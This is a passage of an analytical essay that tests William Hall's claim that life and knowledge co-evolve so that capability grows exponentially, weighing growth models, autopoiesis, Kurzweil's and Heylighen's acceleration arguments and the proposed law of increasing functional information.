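# Knowledge, life and the control of resources: does intelligence make capability grow ever faster?

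## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In a 2014 talk, William P. Hall, an evolutionary biologist who had moved into managing engineering knowledge in industry, argued that life and knowledge have to evolve together. From this he concluded that knowledge grows exponentially, and so does the capability to control a planet. His is one of a group of theories in which knowledge helps produce more knowledge. People who know more can win more food and energy, which support more people, who then find out more things. Biologists, economists and historians disagree about whether this loop speeds up and what might stop it.

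Hall says in *Physical Basis for the Emergence of Autopoiesis, Cognition and Knowledge* (2011) that he wrote his doctorate on how species form and how their chromosomes change, then spent two years on the theory of knowledge in biology. He moved into industry in 1981 and worked for Australia's largest defence contractor from 1990 to 2007. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists his 2003 paper on maintenance knowledge in large engineering projects. He brought the two careers together in *Biological nature of knowledge in the learning organisation* (2005), which treated large organisations as living things that evolve and learn.

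Hall's readers have mostly come from his second career, in knowledge management. RealKM's *Brain power* (2017), an article for knowledge managers, calls his work "seminal" in that field. Biologists have shown much less interest, and Hall complains that mainstream biology has virtually ignored the definition of life he builds on. Most of the evidence on his claim therefore comes from people who were working on something else.

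### Four claims in one

Hall's argument runs together four claims, and any of them could be true while another is false:

1. Life and knowledge cannot exist apart.
2. Competition for limiting resources makes living things more complex and gives them more know-how.
3. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially.
4. This growth brings control of a planet.

The most philosophical of the claims is Hall's statement that autopoiesis and "the construction of knowledge are inseparable aspects of physical phenomena". The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" to describe a system that continually produces its own parts and boundary. Hall follows the philosopher Karl Popper in using "knowledge" to mean solutions to problems of survival, whether they are in genes, brains, customs, books or machines. Even if this is right, it implies nothing about how fast knowledge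 grows. A bacterium that makes the same enzymes as its distant ancestors is alive and has knowledge in this sense, but its stock of knowledge may not have grown at all.

The claim could also be false without much effect on the rest of the argument, because growth could still be exponential. RealKM held that computers are not autopoietic and will not be for some time, but that people would soon have reason to credit them with genuine knowledge. If so, something that is not alive can have knowledge, at least once living things have built it.

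A limiting resource is one whose scarcity sets how far a population or activity can grow, such as nitrogen for a wheat field or nesting holes for a colony of birds. Rivals for such a resource plausibly come under pressure to find better ways of getting it, but that pressure might produce only slow improvement. Knowledge might also grow exponentially for reasons that have little to do with scarcity, such as people with a surplus having time to be curious, or people sharing what they find. The further claim that competition for limiting resources makes knowledge grow exponentially therefore needs its own evidence.

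### Capability and control

Capability means the range and size of the physical changes that an organism, a group or a civilisation can bring about. The physicist David Deutsch defines wealth similarly, as "the set of all transformations that you are capable of bringing about" (quoted in tim.blog, 2023). He adds that he doubts a number can describe wealth very well. This doubt is a problem for the claim that capability grows exponentially, since exponential growth describes how a number changes.

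Whether growth looks exponential can depend on what is counted. A hypothetical workshop masters one new technique every year, and each product can either use or omit each technique. After ten years the workshop has 10 techniques and 1,024 possible products. After twenty it has 20 techniques and 1,048,576 possible products. The number of techniques grows steadily, taking longer to double each time, while the number of possible products doubles every year. Most of those products would presumably be useless, so counting only the useful ones would give a third measure. Both figures are correct, so a statement that knowledge or capability grows exponentially has little content until someone says what they are counting. In practice, researchers use proxies such as population, energy use or the number of scientific papers, and each can become a poorer measure of what it stands for.

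Control, a narrower idea than capability, is the ability to bring a system to a chosen state and hold it there. Someone who sets fire to a house raises its temperature by hundreds of degrees but has little control over it, while a thermostat controls the temperature with changes of only two or three degrees. Control requires some capability, because a thermostat is useless without a boiler, but it also requires a target, a way to tell how far the system is from that target, and a way to correct the error before it grows.

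Hall's *On the down-hill road to extinction*, a post for the Australian climate campaign Vote Climate One after the Victorian state election of November 2022, illustrates the difference between capability and control. Its main photograph, from March 1938, shows a tractor on the plains of south-western Colorado, which a few years of ploughing and the droughts of that decade had turned into bare dust. The tractor is cutting terraces along the contours to repair some of the damage. Farmers had the capability to transform the plains well before 1938, but it is less clear that they had control over them, and the terraces were an attempt to gain some.

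Hall tends to blur the difference in his wording. In the same post he writes of humanity's "exponentially increasing consumption, control, and destruction of biological resources", as if the three rose together. Yet his argument separates them. He writes that humans have become powerful enough to alter the atmosphere, the oceans, the land and the living world, and that on their present course this power is taking them towards collapse. He had spent more than ten years on a book about how humans and their technologies evolved together, but about six years before the post (around 2016) he came to think that finishing it was largely pointless, because few people would be left to read it.

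This is campaign writing, and Hall's forecast is grimmer than the assessments of the United Nations' climate panel, which he calls "hyperconservative". If he was right in 2022, the growth of knowledge had given people enormous capability over the planet but very little control of it. His fourth claim would then hold only if "control" means just the power to cause large changes. Measurements of the planet can help to settle whether people have gained control or only that power.

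### Four kinds of growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant proportional rate, like money at a fixed rate of compound interest. If x is the quantity and r the rate, the amount added per unit of time is rx. At 2 per cent a year, a quantity doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size. The yearly additions get larger, so people often describe exponential growth as "accelerating", even though the proportional rate stays constant.

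In the stricter sense, growth accelerates when its proportional rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. "Ever faster" has to mean this if it is to add anything to "exponential". Hall's claim of exponential growth is then more modest than the claim that growth gets ever faster.

Hyperbolic growth is a form of accelerating growth. In the simplest case, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity x, so the amount added per unit of time is ax², where a is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. No population or stock of machines can do that, so a hyperbolic curve that fits past data well must eventually stop fitting. We can't tell from the curve whether the quantity will then level off, crash or keep growing more slowly.

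Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the equation in 1838 as a model of population. The amount added per unit of time is rx(1 − x/K), where x is the population, r is its growth rate when small, and K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, which represents increasing competition for food or space.

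The table shows how many years each doubling takes in four invented cases. In every case the quantity starts at 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years. In the accelerating case the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the next a third as long, then a quarter, and so on. The logistic case has a ceiling of 20.

| Growth | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
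| Exponential | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accelerating, never infinite | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Logistic | 100 | 109 | 131 | 240 | never |

The two middle rows have the same first two doubling times, so those alone can't show which path the quantity will follow. The hyperbolic doubling times add up to 200 years, at which point the formula gives infinity. In the other row, the sum of 100, 50, 33, 25 and so on grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date.

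The resemblance is closer still between the other curves. At year 50 the exponential quantity is 1.41, the logistic 1.42 and the hyperbolic 1.33. An estimate of ancient population accurate to within ten per cent could not distinguish them. By year 190 the hyperbolic quantity has reached 20 and is clearly distinct, but the exponential and logistic ones are still close, at 3.7 and 3.6. The ceiling has barely slowed logistic growth, even after nearly two doublings.

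Each formula sets the proportional growth rate according to the size already reached. Over a stretch in which the size hardly changes, the rate hardly changes either, and growth at a constant proportional rate is exponential. Any smoothly growing quantity looks exponential over a short enough stretch, so a good exponential fit over one or two doublings is very weak evidence about what comes next.

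A better test is to calculate the proportional growth rate at many dates and plot it against the size of the quantity. Exponential growth gives a flat line, and accelerating growth gives a rising one. In the simplest hyperbolic case, the rising line is straight and passes through the origin. Logistic growth gives a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling. But the test needs data over several doublings, which for slow-growing quantities means going back to periods with poor figures.

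Verhulst's equation also exposes a gap in Hall's argument. In the equation, competition for a limiting resource stops growth. Hall's argument also needs competition to produce know-how that raises the ceiling, by opening up a new resource or getting more out of the old one. Growth would then be a series of S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. From a distance, such a series can look exponential, accelerating or slowing, depending on how soon each new ceiling arrives and how much higher it is, and competition alone doesn't determine either.

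### Four positions and the evidence they have to meet

Hall claims that competition among living things makes knowledge, and with it control of the planet, grow exponentially. To support this, a fair measure of knowledge would have to keep roughly the same doubling time over many doublings, and there would have to be signs that competition was the cause. Doubling times that kept getting shorter would be a striking discovery, but they would mean that growth was faster than exponential, contrary to Hall's claim. The claim about control needs different evidence, namely cases in which people chose a state for some planetary system, brought the system to it and kept it there.

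A bolder view is that change accelerates by a general law, in both evolution and technology. Such a law is easy to refute in principle, since one long stall in something it covers should count heavily against it. Choosing the data is difficult, however, because people remember recent milestones far better than remote ones, so a list of "major events" will cluster near the present almost regardless of what happened. Supporters of a law need to set a rule for what counts as an event before they look at the dates.

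Others hold that knowledge speeds up its own growth only under certain conditions, above all when enough of the resources it brings in are reinvested in producing more knowledge. If they are right, comparisons between places and periods should show faster growth where this reinvestment was strong, and stalled or reversed growth where it broke down. This test fails if supporters choose the conditions after seeing the results, because they can then make the theory fit any history.

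The remaining position is that growth slows, because each improvement takes more effort than the last or because physical limits constrain it. Its supporters have to show that the proportional growth rate falls even when people put in at least as much effort as before. They also have to look beyond any single technology. Piston steam engines, for example, stopped improving long ago, but power stations switched to turbines.

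## Hall's argument that life and knowledge evolve together

Hall set out most of this argument in a 2011 working paper and in talks, chiefly the one in 2014. One part appeared in his 2005 article in the journal *The Learning Organization*. Published assessments are hard to find, and RealKM's praise comes in a footnote to an article that doesn't go through his reasoning, so the argument can be judged mostly on its own merits.

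### What makes something alive

In 1960 a medical student asked Maturana what had begun 3.8 billion years ago that let him say living things began then. Maturana had no clear answer. Biologists often answer such questions with a list of properties, such as growth, metabolism and reproduction, but a mule is alive and generally can't reproduce. Maturana and Varela left reproduction out of their definition and defined a living system as one that keeps producing itself.

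In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe turned this idea into six criteria. The table applies them to *Escherichia coli*, a human gut bacterium, and to a business firm, which Hall also regards as autopoietic.

| Criterion | What it requires | *E. coli* | A firm, according to Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | An identifiable boundary | The cell membrane | Membership, badges, walls and gates |
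| Complex | Distinct components | Proteins, fats, DNA | People, machines, bank accounts |
| Mechanistic | Components that act on one another | Enzymes drive chemical reactions | People follow routines in return for rewards |
| Self-differentiated | Components of the boundary that hold it together by their own interactions | Fatty molecules line up in water to form a sheet | The firm's own rules settle who and what belongs to it |
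| Self-producing | Internal processes that make the boundary | Enzymes make new membrane from absorbed food | The firm recruits and trains its members |
| Autonomous | Internal processes that make the other components, or put outside materials to work in making them | The cell builds its own proteins, with the help of water and metals from outside | The firm replaces people who leave and equipment that wears out |

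A bacterium persists even though its molecules are constantly changing. The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi, one of the few natural scientists to take up autopoiesis, explains that the cell works from inside its own boundary to regenerate the components its metabolism uses up. A candle flame also keeps its shape while its matter changes, but it does not make its own wax or wick.

### Why staying alive takes knowledge

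Hall introduces knowledge, which is not mentioned in the six criteria, by considering time. A bacterium that is producing itself now may stop within an hour if the water turns salty or the food runs out. If it lasts through many such disturbances, its structure probably includes something that counteracts them. A self-producing system without such arrangements would soon fall apart. Hall counts any such arrangement as a solution to a problem of survival, and therefore as knowledge in Popper's sense.

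Popper explained where the solutions come from with a cycle he wrote as P1 → TT → EE → P2. P1 is a problem, TT stands for tentative theories about how to solve it, EE is the elimination of errors, and P2 is the new problem that remains. He meant the scheme to cover all organisms as well as scientists. A variation in an organism's body can serve as a tentative theory, and death eliminates the errors.

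An imaginary ancestor of *E. coli* can illustrate the cycle. Its first problem, P1, is that glucose, its preferred sugar, often runs out while lactose, the sugar in milk, is still available. Copying errors in DNA give some of its descendants an enzyme that splits lactose well and others one that splits it badly. These enzymes are the tentative theories. Cells with bad enzymes starve or divide more slowly. The survivors then have a new problem, P2, because making the enzyme when there is no lactose wastes energy.

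Real *E. coli* also solves P2. A protein sits on the DNA and blocks the genes for digesting lactose. When lactose enters the cell, a product of it binds to the protein, the protein comes off the DNA, and the cell starts making the enzyme. François Jacob and Jacques Monod described this switch in 1961. The bacterium has no brain, but it behaves differently depending on whether lactose is present, and this helps it survive.

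Hall also argues that there can be no knowledge without life. A solution exists only for something that has a problem, and it becomes established only because the things that have it survive while others don't. When a bacterium bursts, whatever was useful in its arrangement is lost, unless relatives or stray DNA preserve it. Hall concludes that life and knowledge have to begin together, and that each then helps the other continue.

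### Does self-production always involve knowledge?

In *Autopoiesis with or without cognition* (2004), the philosopher Michel Bitbol and Luisi discussed a case that seems to separate autopoiesis from cognition. They compared a micro-organism with a vesicle, a tiny bubble of membrane that absorbs a raw material and makes more of itself from it. The vesicle produces itself, but it doesn't adapt to its surroundings as the micro-organism does. They concluded that the lowest level of cognition is a condition for life and doesn't reduce to the lowest level of autopoiesis. On this view, autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient.

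Hall can answer this objection, because Hall's 2005 article added sustainability to the requirements for autopoiesis. A vesicle that can't cope with disturbances would then not qualify. But this makes life and knowledge inseparable largely by definition, because only systems that already have survival knowledge count as fully autopoietic. The claim can still be useful, since a good definition can draw attention to something important, but no experiment on vesicles could refute it.

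Other work in the same tradition is closer to Hall. Damiano and Luisi, in *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, describe life, as self-production, as "a process of cognitive coupling with the environment". But "cognition" here covers very simple kinds of response, and the word "knowledge" usually suggests something more. Bitbol and Luisi distinguish five levels, which RealKM sets out:

- Level 0: the system takes in something from its environment without assimilating it, which is not cognition at all.
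- Level 1: it assimilates what it takes in.
- Level 2: it evolves together with its environment.
- Level 3: it represents things.
- Level 4: it treats things as objects and follows rules that predict them.

They reserve "knowledge" for level 4. Below that level, a system may look knowledgeable, but only to an observer. On this view, the lactose switch is a good adaptation, but it doesn't mean that *E. coli* knows anything about milk.

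RealKM's examples suggest that even very simple organisms can reach level 4. Slime moulds leave a trail as they move and avoid places they have already visited, which RealKM puts at level 3. When experimenters lowered the temperature at regular intervals, the moulds came to anticipate the next drop and changed their behaviour even if it never came. RealKM puts this at level 4.

Hall responds to the charge that he stretches the word "knowledge" by arguing that knowledge can be spread through the whole structure of a system, and doesn't have to be in a code or in anyone's mind. His most extreme example comes from John Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A pattern of five squares called a glider re-forms every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Hall writes that its structure embodies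 the "knowledge" for its self-production, though he keeps the word in inverted commas.

The broad meaning of "knowledge" matters a great deal for the claim about growth, because knowledge spread through the whole structure of a cell has no obvious units to count. It makes little difference to the claim that life and knowledge go together, since anyone who dislikes the word can read "adaptation" instead.

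Survival can also be luck. Hall concedes this when he writes that the survivors "either weren't tested or held an adequate theory". A bacterium may outlive its neighbours because it happened to be on the dry side of a pebble. Repeated tests help to separate luck from knowledge, at least in large populations. If two strains start in equal numbers, and each drought spares 60 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other, the better strain makes up about 55 per cent of the survivors after one drought and about 86 per cent after ten. In a small population, though, a few unlucky deaths can wipe out the better strain early. Selection is therefore better evidence for Hall's view of long-lived lineages than for any claim about a single survivor.

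### From structure to code

So far, the bacterium's knowledge could be entirely in the arrangement of its parts. The biophysicist Howard Pattee made a further distinction between a description and the thing it describes, which he called the "epistemic cut". For example, a stretch of DNA can specify an enzyme that digests lactose, but the DNA can't digest lactose itself. Pattee argued that knowledge which organisms can inherit or communicate depends on this division, because a cell can store and copy a description without carrying it out.

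Pattee also distinguished the laws of chemistry, which apply everywhere and always, from controls, which are local and conditional. The lactose switch follows the same chemistry as everything else in the gut, but its effect depends on a DNA sequence that *E. coli* inherited. DNA specifies the proteins that copy and read it, so the description and the machinery depend on each other. Pattee called this loop "semantic closure" and said it made the origin of life hard to explain.

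Hall fits this division into Popper's three "worlds". World 1 is physical reality, including every molecule in the bacterium. World 2 is knowledge embodied in a living system, such as the cell's disposition to respond to lactose or a person's ability to ride a bicycle. World 3 is knowledge in a lasting code, which others can use at another time and place. Popper usually gave theories and the contents of books as examples of World 3, and added the genetic code "if we like". Hall includes it without reservation. He is stricter than Popper about speech. Because it vanishes once spoken, he holds that human words properly enter World 3 only with writing.

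There is a chicken-and-egg problem here. If life needs control information and control information comes only from life, neither seems able to start. Hall's solution is that the earliest knowledge needed no code. He imagines the following stages:

1. Energy flowing through a chemical mixture creates short-lived cycles of reactions, rather as a stream creates eddies. Some cycles make more of their own ingredients, and when they break up they leave these behind, which makes similar cycles likelier.
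2. A few systems happen to have a structure that counteracts disturbances, and they last.
3. They grow until they break into pieces, and some pieces include enough of the working parts to carry on. This is a crude form of inheritance.
4. Some of the working parts are molecules like RNA, which can both speed up reactions and serve as a template for copies of themselves. Copying the molecule then also copies a solution, and the molecule gradually becomes a code.

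Hall says that nobody can ever know the history in detail and that he offers only a plausible path. In 2010, Vasas and colleagues doubted that systems without genes could evolve very far. Hall replies that they overlooked the useful ingredients that failed systems release into their surroundings. Those ingredients would make new systems more likely to form, but it's less clear that they would preserve a particular improvement, as evolution requires. The path from the crude inheritance to the genetic code is the least certain part of his account.

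### Are firms alive?

Hall, unlike Maturana, wants the same theory to cover human groups. By 2002 Maturana had decided that autopoiesis happens only among molecules, because only molecules produce more of their own kind just by interacting, without outside support. Employees, for example, don't produce new employees just by working together.

Hall replies that Maturana was looking at the wrong scale. Following Herbert Simon, who studied how complex systems consist of smaller systems, he argues that anything with all six properties should count, whatever its size. He suggests that people find it hard to see a firm as an individual because they are among its parts. The wording of the criteria partly supports him, since it allows a system to make its boundary from elements that enter from outside. *E. coli* also absorbs some ready-made ingredients. But employees go home in the evening and stay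 alive if the firm closes, and it was mostly families and schools that produced them.

Researchers on organisations disagree about whether the theory of autopoiesis can be moved from biology to society. Blackman and Henderson, in *Autopoiesis and Dysfunctional Organisational Processes*, note the doubts and use the theory as a metaphor for what goes wrong in firms. *The Autopoiesis of Organizational Knowledge, Learning, and Memory* (2010) mentions that the move is often criticised, and that some critics fault the sociologist Niklas Luhmann for neglecting individuals. Hall also rejects Luhmann's version, in which a social system consists of communications and people are merely its surroundings.

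If Maturana is right, Hall has to give up the idea that a firm is a living thing with knowledge of its own. Most of his argument about growth still holds, because people are alive on anyone's definition and can store what they know in customs and documents whether or not the firm is alive.

### The stores of knowledge

Hall's history of life partly traces the places where solutions have been stored. The 2011 paper dates very few of them, so the table gives commonly accepted dates.

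| Store | Approximate date | Time until the next store |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular structure | After the Earth formed, 4.5 billion years ago | Up to 1 billion years |
| Genes | By 3.5 billion years ago | About 3 billion years |
| Nervous systems | 600 million years ago | About 600 million years |
| Culture, dated by early stone tools | 3 million years ago | About 3 million years |
| Writing | 3300 BC | About 4,750 years |
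| Printing with movable type in Europe | AD 1450 | About 500 years |
| Electronic computers | 1940s | |

Hall gives a reason why each store should speed up change. Genes preserve a solution far more faithfully than a system that breaks in pieces. Bacteria can also share genes by picking up loose DNA from their surroundings, receiving it from viruses, or passing it on by direct contact, whereas an isolated lineage has to wait for its own lucky mutations. But genes have a serious limitation. Hall points out that there is no known way to translate an organism's experience into DNA code, so a genetic solution improves only as some carriers die or leave fewer offspring.

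Hall explains the advantage of a nervous system using the "OODA loop" of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. A pilot observes, orients himself, decides and acts, then starts the loop again by observing the results. In an organism without consciousness, Hall writes, decisions happen through natural selection and each loop takes a generation. An animal that has a memory and can reflect on what it is doing can complete the loop many times in one life.

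Culture lets people pass on what they learn. Writing then lets them examine a statement apart from the person who made it, a point Hall takes from Walter Ong, a scholar of oral cultures. As Popper had noticed, this has the great advantage that people can reject a bad theory instead of dying of it. Printing spread literacy, and with it the habit of criticism. Computers and the internet let people and organisations take more of the world into account.

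Hall's figures complicate the idea that each step is quicker. He says that a person takes seconds to minutes to observe something, think and act, while an organisation in which people must confer takes many minutes, hours or even days. Organisations may still respond better because they draw on more people and information.

Bacteria are an even harder case. In a rich broth, *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes, which gives it 72 generations in a day, while a person who reconsiders a plan once a day completes only one loop. If people still learn faster, it must be because they gain and keep more from each loop, which the loop's length doesn't measure.

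### Accumulation is not a rate

Hall's argument has a gap, which shows when we distinguish turns of the loop from the gain from each turn. Let g be the net knowledge a system gains per turn, and T the length of a turn in years. Knowledge then grows by g/T a year.

If g stays the same, knowledge grows linearly, as in a workshop that masters one technique a year. A new store of knowledge that cuts the turn from a year to a month makes growth twelve times faster, but it's still linear. Exponential growth requires g to be proportional to what the system already knows. If each turn adds 2 per cent, halving its length from a year to six months cuts the doubling time from about 35 years to about 17½, and it stays there until something else changes.

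Selection guarantees neither pattern. It preserves solutions only while they are useful, so a self-producing system that lasts can lose knowledge, although Hall writes that its knowledge is "bound to increase". *Buchnera*, a relative of *E. coli* that lives inside aphids, has only about 600 genes, against more than 4,000 in *E. coli*. Its ancestors lost the rest while living inside aphids, which shelter the bacteria and supply much of what they need. *Buchnera* has survived for well over 100 million years with less genetic knowledge than it started with.

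Hall expects living systems to become more capable, rather than merely survive, because they compete. He argues that as successful systems multiplied, they used up the ready-made ingredients around them, which favoured any that could use less or make what they needed from simpler materials. A cell that evolves the ability to make a scarce ingredient raises the limit on how large its population can grow, whereas Verhulst's equation treats that limit as fixed. But the limit can rise once and then stay the same for a very long time, and we need evidence from fossils and experiments to establish how often competition has raised it.

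The dates of the stores don't support Hall's claim of exponential growth either. If each store multiplied knowledge by about the same factor, exponential growth would require roughly equal intervals between them. From genes onwards the intervals shrink enormously, which would mean growth was faster than exponential. But nobody has measured how much knowledge each store added, so this conclusion depends on the assumption of equal factors. The intervals also don't shrink from the start, because the one from genes to nervous systems was about three times as long as the longest likely one from molecular structure to genes.

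The intervals between new stores also can't keep shrinking for long. The interval between printing and computers was about a tenth of the one between writing and printing. If each later interval were a tenth of the one before, the next store would have arrived in the 1990s, the one after that about five years later, and infinitely many more soon after 2000. Hall doesn't predict this, but his argument offers no other timetable. He explains why a new store is useful but not when one has to appear. Bacteria, for example, have gone more than three billion years without evolving a nervous system.

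One passage in the 2011 paper does imply exponential growth, though Hall uses it for a different purpose. He repeats Simon's parable of two watchmakers who build watches from 1,000 parts, with a 1 per cent chance of interruption each time they add a part. The first watchmaker's unfinished work falls apart at every interruption, and his chance of adding 1,000 parts in a row is about 1 in 23,000. The second builds stable modules of about ten parts, then joins ten modules into a larger one, and so on, so he loses very little work when interrupted. Simon calculated that the first watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

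Hall concludes that living things built from modules can evolve much faster than those that aren't. Simon added that each level of assembly might take about the same time. If so, a system would grow from 10 parts to 100 and then to 1,000 in equal intervals, which is exponential growth. But Simon offered the comparison with evolution as an illustration, and it works only if a stable module is available at every level. It also counts parts, but Hall needs to count solutions, and its equal intervals don't match the very unequal ones between the stores of knowledge.

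## The case for a general law of acceleration

Hall gives no timetable for new stores of knowledge. Several other writers think a single process runs through life and technology, and some extend it to stars and minerals. If they are right, a timetable might follow from that process.

### Each stage builds the next

The best-known version is *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, in which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. DNA let cells record which experiments had worked. Much later, evolution produced a species that could reason and had thumbs, which made tools and then used them to make better ones. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) called this "indirection", because evolution created humans and humans created technology.

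Kurzweil also argues that progress attracts more spending, which raises the growth rate itself. As computers become better value, for example, people spend more on improving them. When one method reaches its limits, he expects another to take over.

Kurzweil's main evidence is the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He estimates that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Over that time engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. The figures are strong evidence because they cover more than twenty doublings even before 1966, but they describe only one, unusually successful technology.

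Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, which alone would be ordinary exponential growth. At that pace, the twenty-first century would see about 14,800 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil's figure is 20,000, presumably because he thinks the doubling time is shrinking. That makes his law one of accelerating growth in the strict sense, but not hyperbolic growth, because he writes that growth rates will stay finite. He uses "the Singularity" to mean a period when change is too fast for unaided people to follow.

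He forecast that within 25 years there would be a century of progress at the 2001 rate. That period ended in January 2026, but the forecast is hard to check because he gave no unit for a year's progress.

The history of life supports the law less well. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) dates cells with nuclei to between 1.8 and 2.7 billion years ago, multicellular organisms to between 1.6 and 2 billion, and the Cambrian explosion, when many new body forms appeared, to 540 million. For almost any dates in those ranges, the gap between multicellular organisms and the Cambrian explosion was longer than the gap between cells with nuclei and multicellular organisms. If the process had been accelerating all along, the later gap should have been shorter.

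### Doing more with less

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, starts his argument in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* with competition for scarce resources, as Hall does. He argues that whoever gets the same result from less effort, time or material has an advantage, and rivals have to catch up or lose. He calls the resulting trend toward efficiency "ephemeralization", a word he takes from the designer Buckminster Fuller. The trend reinforces itself, because efficient tools leave people more time and energy for research and also make the research easier.

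Heylighen combines this with stigmergy, coordination through traces left in shared surroundings. An ant that finds food leaves a scented trail, other ants follow and strengthen it, and the colony gets a good route that no ant planned. Similarly, most Wikipedia contributors never meet, but each responds to the text that others have left. Stigmergy speeds up evolution because one person's solution stays where others can use and improve it. Some improvements also make the shared medium better at spreading solutions.

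His most dramatic figures are for the speed of sending messages. He estimates that a 10,000-byte letter carried on horseback for a month travelled at 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried 3 bits per second, the first links between computers in the 1960s carried 300, and the best optical fibres now carry billions. He estimates that the rate has grown about 100 billion times in 200 years. But this compares one letter with the full capacity of a cable. A rider with 1,000 such letters in his bags carried about 30 bits per second, ten times as many as the telegraph. The telegraph's great advantage was that short messages arrived almost at once.

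The trend towards faster travel in Heylighen's figures has not continued. He wrote that Magellan's ships took more than two years to sail round the world, a plane in 1945 took two weeks, and supersonic planes needed less than a day. But airlines had retired Concorde in 2003 without a new technology ready to replace it, and passengers have flown more slowly since.

He accepts that efficiency has physical limits, since feeding people and moving things always take some matter and energy. He sees no clear limit for information, because people can copy it freely. Extrapolating the growth of technology and population together would give a singularity around 2040, but he is wary of that date.

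*The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes an earlier passage by Heylighen that suggests why the speed of evolution is hard to measure. Suppose one system can survive situations A, B and C, and another can survive C, D and E. There is no absolute way to decide which is fitter, although a system that could survive all five would be fitter than both. Evolution could therefore have a direction even if there is no single number whose growth we could plot.

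The historian of science Jürgen Renn and the biologist Manfred Laubichler propose an "Anthropocene engine", a loop that runs from knowledge to energy to population and back to knowledge. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for an age in which human activity shapes the planet.) In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Renn (2018) also argues that cultural evolution emerged against the background of biological evolution, and that "epistemic evolution" later began as an aspect of culture and now dominates humanity's fate.

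This loop resembles Kurzweil's sequence, but it has no timetable and could stop at any step. A country that burns more coal may get richer without having more children, and extra people may add little to knowledge if they can't go to school. The loop therefore fits the view that acceleration depends on conditions at least as well as it fits a general law.

### A law for stars, minerals and life

Wong, Cleland, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues (2023) made the widest proposal, a "law of increasing functional information", in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. Functional information is a precisely defined quantity that the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003.

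Functional information measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do a job well. Let E be how well a particular arrangement does the job, and let F(E) be the fraction of all possible arrangements that do it at least as well. The functional information, in bits, is then:

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

RNA, for example, is a chain made from four kinds of unit, so a chain of ten units has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Suppose that 1,024 of them bind a certain molecule at least as tightly as the sequence we are studying. That is 1 in 1,024 of all possible sequences, so the functional information is 10 bits. If no other sequence binds as tightly, the functional information is 20 bits, the maximum for a chain of this length. The same sequence might have zero functional information for a different function.

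Szostak measured functional information in real RNA. According to Quanta Magazine, he picked out the molecules that bound to a target, mutated them slightly and repeated the process. The functional information of the best binders moved closer and closer to the theoretical maximum.

Wong and colleagues propose that functional information increases in any system that produces many different arrangements and selects some of them for what they do. A "function" can be as basic as lasting a long time, so the proposal also covers minerals. About 20 kinds of mineral condensed around ageing stars. Heat, pressure, water and life have since produced many more, and Earth now has over 5,900.

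The law describes the direction of evolution but not its speed. Wong and colleagues write that evolution need not be continuous or permanent. A star stops making elements when it explodes, a frozen planet produces almost no new minerals, and living things may evolve slowly while their surroundings stay the same. When Hazen and Szostak simulated evolving computer algorithms in 2007, functional information sometimes rose in sudden jumps.

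The definition also limits growth, because an RNA chain of ten units can have at most 20 bits. Growth has to stop there unless the chains get longer or the job changes. Wong and colleagues expect competition to change the job, citing viruses and cells, which have driven each other to become more sophisticated over billions of years. This supports Hall's view that competition produces know-how, but not his claim that the growth is exponential.

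The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman welcomed the proposal, telling Quanta Magazine that the team had "made these questions legitimate". The astrobiologist Sara Walker doubted that anyone could test it and asked what an experiment would look for. Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate functional information for most physical objects, or even for one living cell. He compares this with the asteroid belt, where exact calculation is also impossible but approximations are good enough to steer a spacecraft. I think most astronomers would call this comparison too generous to the law, because they can check their approximations against the positions of real asteroids, and nobody has an equivalent check for a cell.

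Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered a critic by arguing that simple things can remain widespread as complexity increases, and that their view is not centred on humans. The survival of simple organisms such as bacteria therefore can't count as evidence against the law, but this also makes the law harder to refute.

Some researchers have adopted the law. *Biological arrow of time*, a 2024 paper, treats rising functional information as one reflection of time's direction. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* credits the law with describing evolution's direction quantitatively, although nobody can yet supply the quantities for whole organisms. Hazen and Wong went further in their book *Time's Second Arrow* (2026), calling evolution "a universal phenomenon, in play since the Big Bang" in a passage quoted by their institution, Carnegie Science.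 A reviewer on the commentary site Integral World found the book ambitious but thought its claim to a new law of nature needed much more scrutiny.

### From a list of events to a date

People who expect acceleration to reach a climax on a particular date usually get the date by extending a curve. The longest curves come from lists of milestones. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025), Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto analysed two of these lists. One, which they credit to Theodore Modis and Kurzweil, has 27 events, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The other, by Alexander Panov, has 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

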